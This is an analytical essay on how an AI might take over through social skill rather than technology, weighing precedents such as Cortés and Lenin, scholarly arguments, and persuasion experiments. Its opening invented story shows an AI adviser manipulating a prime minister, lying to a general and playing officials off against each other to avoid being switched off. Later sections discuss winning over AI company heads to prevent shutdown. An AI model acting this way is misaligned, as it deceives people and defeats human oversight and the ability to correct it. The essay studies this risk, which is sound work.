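# AI takeover through social skill: political office, binding agreements and the disruption of human coordination

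## What a takeover by social skill would be

An AI takeover is a process in which AI systems seize power and disempower humanity. In the best-known versions, the AI wins through technical superiority: it out-invents everyone, breaks into the world's computers or builds weapons nobody can counter. In another version, it wins mainly through social skill. It gains political office or steers those who hold it, arranges agreements that are hard to leave, and keeps its opponents from acting together. Such an AI need not be cleverer than all of humanity. People start out with the land, the factories and the police, but they can use these against the AI only if they act together.

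An invented story illustrates how the parts fit together. A party in a mid-sized country uses an AI system as its campaign adviser. The system is no better at physics than a good student, but it is exceptionally good with people. It picks a likeable junior minister, coaches her through two leadership contests and talks three rivals into standing aside. Within four years she is prime minister and hardly ever makes a decision without it. The system then arranges agreements under which two neighbouring states join an electricity grid that it runs, the big pension funds buy into its data centres, and the public-sector union gets a wage guarantee that lapses if the government ever drops the system. Eventually a general, the head of the union and a neighbour's foreign minister grow alarmed. Together they could have the system switched off, but it talks to each of them alone. It falsely tells the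 general that the union will never strike. It offers the union a better guarantee, and it offers the foreign minister the river rights her government has wanted for decades. The system stays on because each of them waits to see what the others do.

The prime minister here is a *human proxy*, a person who holds office, money or authority and uses it as an AI wishes, knowingly or not. The grid, the pension deal and the wage guarantee are *entangling agreements*, which give each party something to lose if it later acts against whoever arranged them. The last move is *divide and conquer*, defeating a stronger group by giving its members different incentives or dealing with them one at a time.

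### Social acumen and intelligence

*Social acumen* is skill in reading people, winning trust, persuading, bargaining and building coalitions. It overlaps with general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many fields, but people often have one without the other. Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, spoke so little that colleagues joked about a unit of one word per hour. Charles Manson had little schooling but built a cult whose members killed for him. A *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, would have social acumen too, but the AI in the story has social acumen without a superintelligence's other abilities.

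People may never build a machine with that lopsided profile. Two comments on the LessWrong forum post *slightly super persuasion will do* support opposite views on this. One commenter imagines a likeable, not especially clever AI to which several talented people become attached. They do the hard work for it, such as winning it the favor of a politician who normally avoids computers. The other commenter expects machines to pass humans in mathematics long before they do so in persuasion, because persuading others has affected reproductive success for a very long time and evolution has tuned the human mind for it. This commenter is not sure, though, since language models already write good legal arguments. If the second view is right, an AI that out-persuades everybody will probably be formidable at much else too. The story's AI would then be a poor forecast of what such a machine would be like,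 but the story might still describe how it would take over, since an AI with many strengths could find talking easier than fighting.

### Four skills that are easy to run together

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. A doctor who gets a smoker to quit by showing him a scan of his lungs has persuaded him. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as when a seller invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer along. The literature on AI risk often uses "persuasion" for both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, describes persuasion as strong influence that may change people's minds even against their own interests. It gives a subtler example of manipulation, in which an AI builds up trust over a long period, then nudges a person who is choosing between two actions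 towards the one that suits its plan. A rough way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the influence would still work if the person learned how it was done, as it could with the smoker.

*Negotiation* settles terms between parties whose interests partly conflict. It can work without changing anyone's beliefs, because it changes what is on offer. For example, a landlord might lower the rent in exchange for the tenant signing for three years instead of one. *Coordination* is getting several people to act together. Ten employees may each be willing to sign a complaint if the other nine do, and a colleague who collects their promises to sign has coordinated them.

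Left to themselves, the ten may never sign. They face a *collective action problem*, in which all would gain if all acted but each has reason not to act alone. If they stay silent because each expects the others to, the result is a *coordination failure*, an outcome worse for all of them than if they had all signed. They often lack *common knowledge*, the condition in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If ten people privately dislike the manager, saying so in the same room makes their dislike common knowledge.

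The story's AI reaches office mainly by persuasion, coaching a candidate and winning over rivals, and it secures its agreements by negotiation. In the last step it stops people from coordinating, which also takes persuasion and negotiation, since it lies to the general and bargains with the union. These abilities are distinct, so a good test of one is weak evidence about the others. A system might write good campaign speeches and be hopeless at negotiating a three-sided treaty.

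### What people would lose

The story has no single day on which everything changes, though the word "takeover" suggests one. Whether the story counts as a takeover depends on what it means for humanity to lose power. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over people, meaning the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power over people can also be harmless. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and benefit, and nobody would say that the coach disempowers them. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over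 the decisions that shape civilisation. Neither elections nor a human dictator would then affect those decisions.

Domination comes early in the story. The AI gets the prime minister, and through her the country, to do things they would not otherwise have done. On one view that Bales discusses, power over people is illegitimate, and so counts as domination, unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them. The AI is pursuing its own ends, so it dominates the citizens even if their electricity bills fall. On a looser view, it is enough that people do benefit, whatever the holder's motive, so a pensioner who gets a healthy return is not dominated. Bales prefers the stricter view, which seems right for this case because an AI that rules through attractive deals could otherwise avoid the charge of domination by being generous.

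People in the story are hardly incapacitated. They still work, eat and marry, and Bales allows that an AI that directs human labour by paying for it might even improve daily life. The danger grows if the AI has what he calls broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. Such an AI would always have more to gain, so it would have a motive to get as much work as possible out of people and to treat even small interference as a threat.

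Disenfranchisement fits best, though only in part. Elections continue while the AI settles which treaties bind the country and where its investment goes, but disenfranchisement concerns civilisation as a whole, and this case involves only one country and two neighbours. Bales connects this kind of loss with losing "power-with", the ability to act together with others for shared ends, which the AI attacks when it takes the general and the union leader aside. In a footnote he considers an AI that steers civilisation indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. He does not class this as disenfranchisement but thinks that it raises similar issues. An AI that governed by winning every public argument would be such a case, because people would still make the decisions but would choose what the AI wanted.

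Bales's paper discusses social skill only briefly, at a point where the argument that AI would disempower humans could succeed or fail. The simplest version of that argument assumes that force is the best way for an AI to obtain human labour and remove human threats. Bales doubts this, because people would retaliate, would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might ally with some AIs against others if several were competing. Trade could be safer for the AI. He grants that an AI might instead use "economic levers and social manipulation" to gain power without force, and compares this to critics' complaints about the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative. But he adds that this complicates the argument, because its proponents must then explain why economic relations would leave people disempowered. The scenario described above needs the same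 explanation, since everyone in it signs willingly and yet one side must end up unable to get out.

The paper covers the other elements of the story only briefly. It mentions political power in passing, as something AI systems might seize. The binding agreements it discusses are between AIs. If a coalition of systems could easily take control, its members might sign a contract to do so and to promote every member's goals, which would make takeover attractive even to systems with modest aims. Bales stresses that this assumes a great deal about what AIs can do and how well they coordinate.

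Bales also argues that an AI has reason to hold power over people only if it is strong enough to get that power but weak enough to need human labour or fear human interference. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists, since a system able to subdue people may have no use for them. But he notes that an AI could be strong in the ways needed to seize power and still benefit from human work because it is weak in others. The social route fits this condition unusually well, since the AI adviser can win an election but still needs people to repair power lines.

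Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting these is speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. The story requires less AI empowerment than the radical forms do, since it involves some domination and some disenfranchisement but no starvation. It becomes demanding if the arrangement must also last and spread to the rest of the world.

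### How much advantage is enough

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) listed social manipulation among the abilities that could bring an AI to power. It also defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala argues that this threshold is too high for a study of danger, and adds a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. According to a blog summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala uses "catastrophic" to mean serious damage to well-being on a global scale, with ten million deaths or more.

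The gap between a major and a decisive strategic advantage is wide for an AI that works through people. Sotala points out that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI that reliably steered such a person would have a major strategic advantage from that person's first day in office. It would have a decisive one only if it controlled most of the powerful states at once and kept the rest from joining forces. The death toll in the definition fits this route awkwardly, since an AI that governed several countries mildly and killed nobody would still qualify, but only because it could cause that many deaths.

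People worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have the cognitive abilities needed for a takeover. Sotala also argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it were "dumb" by the standards of the debate. He calls them *crucial capabilities*, names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates, and holds that they could emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence. How strong a capability must be to be dangerous depends on the defences against it. A pathogen that would devastate one world might do little harm in another with better vaccines. Similarly, an AI that could take control of a ministry where the minister listens to a single adviser might fail in one where six officials must sign.

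In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini similarly suggest replacing "superintelligence" with "supercapability", since the argument needs only systems that are highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power. They also give two reasons why AIs might gain power without it. Software is easy to copy, so there could be very many cooperating systems, and people may hand over control because the systems are useful. Sotala describes such a handover at a corporation where an AI is officially only an adviser. Its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so the AI is in charge without having escaped from anything.

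Social skill also affects whether an AI would move against people at all. The Polish edition of Sotala's chapter, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), sets out a simple model that it credits to Shulman. Let P be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and let U stand for how much it values each outcome. Aggression is then rational if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

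Suppose, with made-up numbers, that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 40. The AI will act if P, its chance of success, exceeds 0.4. If human allies would shield it from retaliation, so that a failed attempt is worth 20, the threshold drops to 0.25. Sotala lists protection by allies, or by control of a powerful organisation, among the factors that make an attack more likely, but also notes that an AI may be reluctant to lose its allies or its organisation. If a comfortable position raises the value of cooperation to 60, with failure still worth 20, the threshold rises to 0.5, above the original 0.4. Having many allies therefore makes an attack less risky for the AI but also gives it more to lose, and the model alone does not determine which effect is larger.

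### Neighbouring scenarios

Humans could use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, among other cases, a head of state who pushes for military AI systems to put the leader's commands first. In that case, a person chooses the aim and the AI obeys. The distinction between a human takeover and an AI takeover is less clear when the person only believes they are in control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* imagines a rogue AI that persuades a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages, a bargain that strengthens both. The difference lies in who prevails when the human and the AI disagree. If the dictator can still have the system shut down, and would do so if it defied them, the AI is a tool, even if it flatters the dictator.

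People could also lose their influence without any AI seeking it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and that this need weakens as AI takes over those roles. Politicians keep their offices but turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. From outside, this could look just like the prime minister in the story, who decides nothing without her adviser. But in the story the advice serves the AI's own ends, whereas in gradual disempowerment every system may be doing what its user asked. People lose influence through competition, because those who resist handing work to machines lose out to those who do not. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and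 behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organise even if nobody is playing the general off against the union.

Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related contrast between two paths to AI catastrophe. The "decisive" path is an overt takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, while on the "accumulative" path smaller disruptions add up until they cross a critical threshold. A takeover by social skill has features of both. It moves slowly and through ordinary institutions, like the accumulative path, but an agent is deliberately pursuing the result, as in the decisive one.

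An AI whose aims matched those of the people it served would have no motive to entangle them, so this particular threat would disappear if alignment, the work of giving AI systems the aims their designers intend, succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems would not be enough to remove the threat they describe. The two threats can also reinforce each other. If a government is already used to following machine advice, much of a power-seeking AI's first step is already complete.

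## The argument that social skill could be enough

The case for taking the social route seriously comes down to five premises.

1. Someone can gain power over a society by influencing its members.
2. Humans have done this without superhuman intelligence.
3. An AI could match their social skill and add copies, speed, patience and many simultaneous attempts.
4. Human numbers and resources stop an AI only if people coordinate.
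5. A socially skilled AI could keep people from coordinating.

If all five premises are true, an AI that wanted power could get it without having better weapons or science than everyone else. This would make such a takeover possible, but not necessarily likely. Most of the dispute is over premises 2 and 3, and much of it takes place in blog posts and their comments. The most direct defence is *slightly super persuasion will do*, a reply to a sceptical friend.

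### Power through other people

Rulers hold power because ministers, soldiers and tax collectors carry out their orders, not because of personal strength. These people obey largely because each expects the others to keep obeying. An AI without a body could hold the same kind of power if the same people followed its wishes. The post suggests that it would work through a "portfolio" of human proxies, starting with many and putting more effort into those who get ahead. Some people object that even dictators never fully rule, because other powerful people constrain them. The post argues in response that twentieth-century dictators could still order their subjects to build whatever their armies needed, and that Stalin got the atomic bomb.

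Adam Elkus makes the best case against this premise in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He thinks that takeover stories leave out "friction", the military theorist Clausewitz's word for the obstacles that plans meet in practice. His main example is the invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin planned almost alone, relying on informants to tell him who would collaborate and who would fight. The informants, the spies they reported to and the senior officers above them all passed on what he wanted to hear. An AI that relies on people for information and action could go wrong in the same way. People also learn to cheat machines that manage them, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they colluded to trigger surge prices.

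But Putin kept his hold on Russia after the plan failed. Friction limits what rulers can get done more than it limits their ability to stay in power. An AI might also face less friction, since it could read thousands of officials' messages instead of waiting for a summary, and according to the post, such surveillance would make subordinates easier to control. The drivers are a reason to doubt that the surveillance would work perfectly. Elkus grants that friction does not decisively refute the takeover stories, but it does suggest that an AI steering a government would sometimes blunder, and each blunder would give somebody a reason to ask who had recommended the policy.

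### What Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte had besides charm

The post supports premise 2 with the examples of Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte. None of them had superhuman intelligence, but each had help that he could not have got through social skill.

Lenin achieved little during his years in exile. By 1917 the First World War had wrecked the Russian army's discipline and brought down the tsar, and the Bolsheviks took the capital with armed workers, soldiers and sailors. They then won only about a quarter of the vote for a constituent assembly, dispersed it, and kept power by winning a civil war. Hitler's party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. The party had a paramilitary force, and Hitler became chancellor because conservative politicians thought they could control him. Bonaparte was already a famous general when he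 joined the coup of November 1799. He spoke so badly to the lower house that the deputies shouted him down, and soldiers had to clear the hall.

A sceptic can conclude that these men were lucky, because history offered an opening that someone was bound to take. *slightly super persuasion will do* replies that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, though it concedes that Bonaparte looks more like an opportunist. It adds that agitators can destabilise a stable society, and that an AI could fail for years, as Lenin did, until a crisis came. AI might even cause the crisis by putting many people out of work. The point about waiting is the most convincing, since software does not age. However, developers replace their models often, so an AI could wait only if it survived the upgrades or its successors had the same goals.

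### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo chose examples closer to an AI's starting position. The conquerors he discussed were outsiders with few men and little knowledge of the places they invaded.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlán, through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. A revolt drove him out of the city in 1520. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. After winning, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies.

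Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 soldiers and later governed through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, attributes the conquistadors' success to technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning", though he considers neither advantage overwhelming. He thinks the cunning came from experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had conquered foreign places before and the locals had never faced anything similar. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process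 in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone at once.

Disease is another possible explanation for the Spanish victories. A history textbook, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, gives smallpox as much weight in the fall of Tenochtitlán as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replies in the comments under his essay that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had fled the city and that it struck Cortés's allies too, though he allows that it may have helped by spreading chaos. Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Afonso benefited from neither, but he had better ships, more support from home and the smaller aim of taking only the ports.

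The native allies are a bigger problem for the analogy. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, reports that native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, with the Spaniards in an important but secondary role. On that view, the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, were using him as much as he was using them, and his diplomacy explains less of the result. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk adds that the Spanish left native power structures mostly intact at first, worked through local elites, and took a very long time to gain direct control. An AI that entered a divided society might therefore need less skill than the legend of Cortés suggests, because factions would seek it out as an ally. It would also have to leave local people in charge of much of the society for a long time.

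### Selection on success

All six men are on the list because they won. Many other people tried to lead revolutions, as Lenin did, but failed and are now largely forgotten. Studying only the winners makes their methods look more reliable than they were.

Kokotajlo expected this complaint. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades cannot be a coincidence. He had predicted that there would be a third case, and when he went looking he found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. He also wrote that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. But when asked about failures at a talk, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. The failed expeditions mostly never found an empire, so they are weak evidence about how hard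 it was to conquer one. But the narrow escapes of Cortés and Pizarro suggest that luck mattered a lot.

*slightly super persuasion will do* argues that a conscious, scheming ambition to rule presumably helps people become dictators, because it is rare among people in general but much less rare among dictators. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show how often such people succeed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1 person in 10,000 has this ambition in a population of a billion, which makes 100,000 people. If 100 people become dictators and 50 of them come from this group, the ambitious are about 10,000 times as likely as anyone else to become dictators, but only 1 in 2,000 of them does.

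A portfolio of proxies is meant to overcome these odds. If an AI backed 1,000 such people and their chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 39%.

The proxies would not be independent, though, because those in the same country would compete for the same few offices, and if one were exposed, people would start looking for the others. So the precedents support premise 2 as it stands, since people with ordinary minds have taken over nations. They give much less support to the idea that a skilled agent can take over a nation on demand.

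### Matching human skill and multiplying it

The skills in premise 3 are few, like Sotala's crucial capabilities. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) also says that a dangerous AI need not be general. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) lists the six "cognitive superpowers" that Nick Bostrom thought would speed up an AI's rise: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Of these, the social route mainly needs strategizing and social manipulation.

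The LessWrong post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* combines them in the idea of a *strategically superhuman agent*, an AI agent that is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. It would have the skills of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting how people and groups will behave, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over years while adjusting them as things change. It could be bad at much else. For example, if it could not physically solve a Rubik's Cube, it could pay or persuade someone who can.

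One commenter objects that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money would achieve little. The post's author replies that, by definition, an agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on its strategy. This defends the definition, but a definition that includes resources cannot be used to show that skill would be enough to acquire them.

There is good direct evidence that AI can match human persuaders, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI beat elite debaters, though its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Conversation is only one part of social skill, but the rest of premise 3 does not depend on an AI talking better than the best humans. Copies of a system could advise hundreds of candidates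 at once and share what they learn, while a campaign manager works for one candidate at a time. If Kokotajlo is right that the conquistadors' advantage came from experience, a system that pooled the experience of all its copies would have a similar advantage in politics.

A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that if an AI could simulate a person accurately enough, it could try many arguments on the simulation and use the one that worked best. Another commenter doubts that persuasion depends mainly on arguments. Charles Manson used drugs and power games on his followers, and the same words have a different effect when a large, frightening man says them than when a child does. A third replies that AI can also produce voices and video, and can recruit a charismatic human to speak for it.

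### A low ceiling

Perhaps nobody can be much better at politics than the best politicians already are. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room above human performance "headroom" and points out that some tasks have almost none. No machine will beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, for example. Politics may also have little headroom, because chance events overwhelm good plans and people resist anyone they suspect of manipulating them. Most famous politicians rose only once, in one country and one period, so it is hard to tell whether they were exceptionally able or suited to the moment.

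In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think this is one of many areas where the outcome is so random that trained humans are already close to the best possible performance. They complain that tests of AI persuasion usually require subjects to give up nothing, or very little, such as a £20 bonus donated to charity.

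The first of two good replies is that noise matters less over many contests than in a single one. Suppose an AI's candidates each had a 55% chance of winning, instead of 50%, in a legislature with 101 seats. That edge would be barely noticeable in any one seat, but if the seats were independent, the AI's side would win a majority about 84% of the time. Real seats are not independent, because a national scandal moves all of them together, so the true advantage would be smaller. Still, if success in a noisy field depends mostly on finding the right audience and making many attempts, as it seems to in sales, software that can make a million attempts is well placed to succeed. Grace also notes that even a slight advantage over one's opponent can be enough in a competitive task.

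The second reply is that an AI might rarely need to persuade people to act against their own interests. In the invented story of the AI adviser, the union leader accepts a wage guarantee that benefits union members, and the foreign minister gets river rights her government wants. Although each of them gains from their own deal, the deals together leave them all worse off. The AI could therefore win even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is entirely right.

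### Intelligence is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object more broadly that the debate has focused on intelligence when it is power that matters, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, though biologically almost the same, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that power must grow with them, since people can limit a system's access, audit it, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs.

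Grace illustrates the objection with two people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, struggles all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from his society and his place in it. Even within one society, the cleverest people do not rule. Grace reports that elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average and that Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. An AI might have no property, vote or salary, and people might treat it with suspicion.

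This works well against the idea that a clever machine would automatically come out on top, but less well against social skill in particular, because people without property or office use social skill to get others to give them some. Mensa selects for IQ, and a group selected for skill at building coalitions would look more like a parliament. In a scenario where AI systems lack rights and money but speak very persuasively, Grace herself sees "a constant risk of people willingly handing them power", for example because the systems say that they are an oppressed minority. The main protection in her scenario is that everyone understands what the systems are really after, but a persuasive AI would try to change that public understanding.

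### A market that pushes back

The sceptical friend in *slightly super persuasion will do* also thinks that power is like an efficient financial market, where easy profits disappear quickly because so many people are looking for them. Many able people want power, so no easy route to it stays open for long, and when a newcomer starts to rise the others react. Societies notice strange events and adapt to them, unlike a computer, which a hacker can control a minute after finding a flaw.

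The post concedes that something like this market has existed, but argues that it has failed against political geniuses in troubled times. Revolutions are common, and some dictators have held power until they died. This is a fair argument that the market can fail, but a weaker one against the claim that it usually works. An AI's rivals might also react much faster than Lenin's did, because they would have AI of their own. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys, which leaves everything as it was. One commenter on the post hopes that widely available AI persuasion would spread power more evenly, since many more people could compete for it.

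Competition can also help the AI. If a candidate with an excellent AI adviser beats one without, every serious candidate will want an adviser, and competition will favor those who trust their advisers most. Kokotajlo describes a similar path in which a faction with AI advisers defeats one without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. Rival AIs protect people only if at least some of them serve the people they advise. If every party uses the same model, or different models with similar hidden aims, those aims may prevail whichever party wins.

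### Numbers and the off switch

People vastly outnumber an AI's proxies and run the power stations, which lends support to premise 4. But the premise is too strong if "coordinate" means a mass movement, because some people could stop an AI almost alone. If the AI runs in only one data centre, for example, whoever operates it can cut the electricity. *slightly super persuasion will do* accordingly argues that an AI would first try to win over the heads of AI companies, and that they would be easier to persuade than most people because their position selects for those who expect AI to turn out well. With one of them on its side, the AI could reach nearly a billion users and influence the code that the company's models write for everyone else. Once copies are running in several countries under different owners, shutting down one data centre would not stop the AI, and the premise becomes much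 more plausible.

Premise 5 is the most demanding, since the AI must keep succeeding while its opponents need to succeed only once. If it tells the general one thing and the union leader another, a single phone call between them could undo its efforts. The conquest of Mexico is only a partial precedent for this. Cortés's potential opponents never united. Some city-states stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to stay neutral, and others joined him and later left. But the hostilities among them predated his arrival. It is harder to divide people who already trust each other, and they could use their own AI systems to compare what each of them had heard.

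### The dependence objection

A commenter on the same post grants all five premises and asks what the AI would gain. The commenter imagines an AI that can persuade anyone but cannot run civilisation without people, perhaps because it cannot solve robotics. People would still have to mine copper, make chips and repair power lines, so the AI could not kill them or let them starve, and if it treated them badly they would work badly. The commenter wonders how this would differ from a company boss who settles on a set of values and convinces people to live by them.

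The objection rules out some outcomes, since an AI in this position could not discard humanity. However persuasive it was, its subjects would keep some bargaining power, because a general strike would threaten its existence. It would have to keep persuading them year after year. It might even do better as an ordinary supplier, trading advice for electricity and chips without the effort and risk of ruling anyone.

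But rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Dependence limits how badly an AI can treat people, but it does not guarantee them any say. After the conquest, the Spanish relied on native elites and the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and they extracted enormous wealth. Bales's point about the Goldilocks zone applies here too, since an AI that needs human labour has a reason to want control over it. The comparison with the company boss is less reassuring than it sounds, because a boss who fixed a whole society's values for good would have taken something very important from everyone else, and people can at least expect a boss to die.

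Another commenter answers that the AI would not stay dependent on humans. It would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that can run an economy by themselves, and only then take over. It would not have to invent the robots, because it could pay human engineers to do that. The commenter adds, ironically, that events would look much the same if alignment really had been solved, except for the takeover at the end. A government that saw robots spreading quickly and trusted AI systems recommending more of them could not tell from that alone whether alignment had been solved or the AI was preparing to take over.

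The reply is a large concession, because it divides the takeover into two stages and social skill is enough only for the first, while the AI is still vulnerable. To become permanently independent of people, the AI needs machines that can replace them. The second stage therefore depends on robotics, factories and energy, which is the kind of technical advantage that the social route was supposed to do without. Building an automated economy would also probably take years, during which people could still strike, investigate or change their minds.

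### Altman's forecast, three years on

How much this matters in practice depends partly on which abilities AI develops first. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to surpass humans at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes" (post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). He did not say what those outcomes might be, as Fox News (2023) noted.

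He came closer to saying so two years later in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. Altman said he worried about AI models taking over the world by accident. He suggested that if the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince people of things without intending to. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman's scenario depends on the same belief about how much talk can persuade people, but it would not fit the five premises, which describe an agent pursuing power.

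By late 2026, the strongest evidence of superhuman ability was in mathematics, where AI was proving famous theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. AI had no comparable achievement in persuasion. It was more persuasive than people in text experiments, but its effects outside them looked modest.

Altman's forecast has not strictly failed, because he compared persuasion with general intelligence, and a system can prove great theorems without being superhuman in general. The text experiments even partly support it. But if his forecast suggested a machine that could persuade everyone before it could do anything else remarkable, that has not happened. The commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* who expected mathematics to come first looks closer to the truth. One likely reason, which the commenter mentioned, is that training works best when a system quickly learns whether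 it succeeded. A computer can check a proof, but it may take months to find out whether a senator has really changed her mind.

The dependence objection is about an AI that can persuade anyone but cannot do difficult technical work. If technical ability comes first, an AI with superhuman social skill could probably also help to design the robots that would free it from people, which would shorten the vulnerable period between the two stages.

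## How persuasive AI is in experiments

Persuasion is probably the easiest part of social skill to test, because a conversation takes about ten minutes and people can report straight away whether they have changed their minds. Researchers have run such tests on more than 100,000 people, mostly by having them type messages to a chatbot.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how strongly they agree with a statement, such as a proposal for a new tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group talk with an AI instructed to change their minds, while people in the control group usually talk with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' average ratings.

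The control group is needed because people's answers can change for reasons other than the conversation. Some people give a slightly different number when asked twice, and a news story might change everyone's views during the study. Such changes affect both groups alike. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group was more open to the idea from the start, so any remaining gap between the groups probably comes from the conversation.

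Suppose both groups start with an average of 45. Afterwards the treatment group averages 57 and the control group 47. The effect is 57 − 47 = 10 percentage points, not 12, because the control group moved by two points without any persuasion. A ten-point effect could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by fifty while the rest stayed put, so it does not mean that one person in ten switched sides.

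### From parity to a clear lead

To compare AI with people, researchers add a group who talk with a human persuader or read a human's message. In early comparisons, AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. If the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) were 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the difference would be half a point.

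This average is a poor guide to current systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025, some of the studies used GPT-3, and in seven of the twelve comparisons people read a single fixed message rather than having a conversation. The results also varied a lot. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered quiz-takers towards an answer more effectively than people who had money at stake did, whether the answer was right or wrong.

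Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table gives the effect of each group of human persuaders compared with the control group, and AI's lead over each, in percentage points.

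| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

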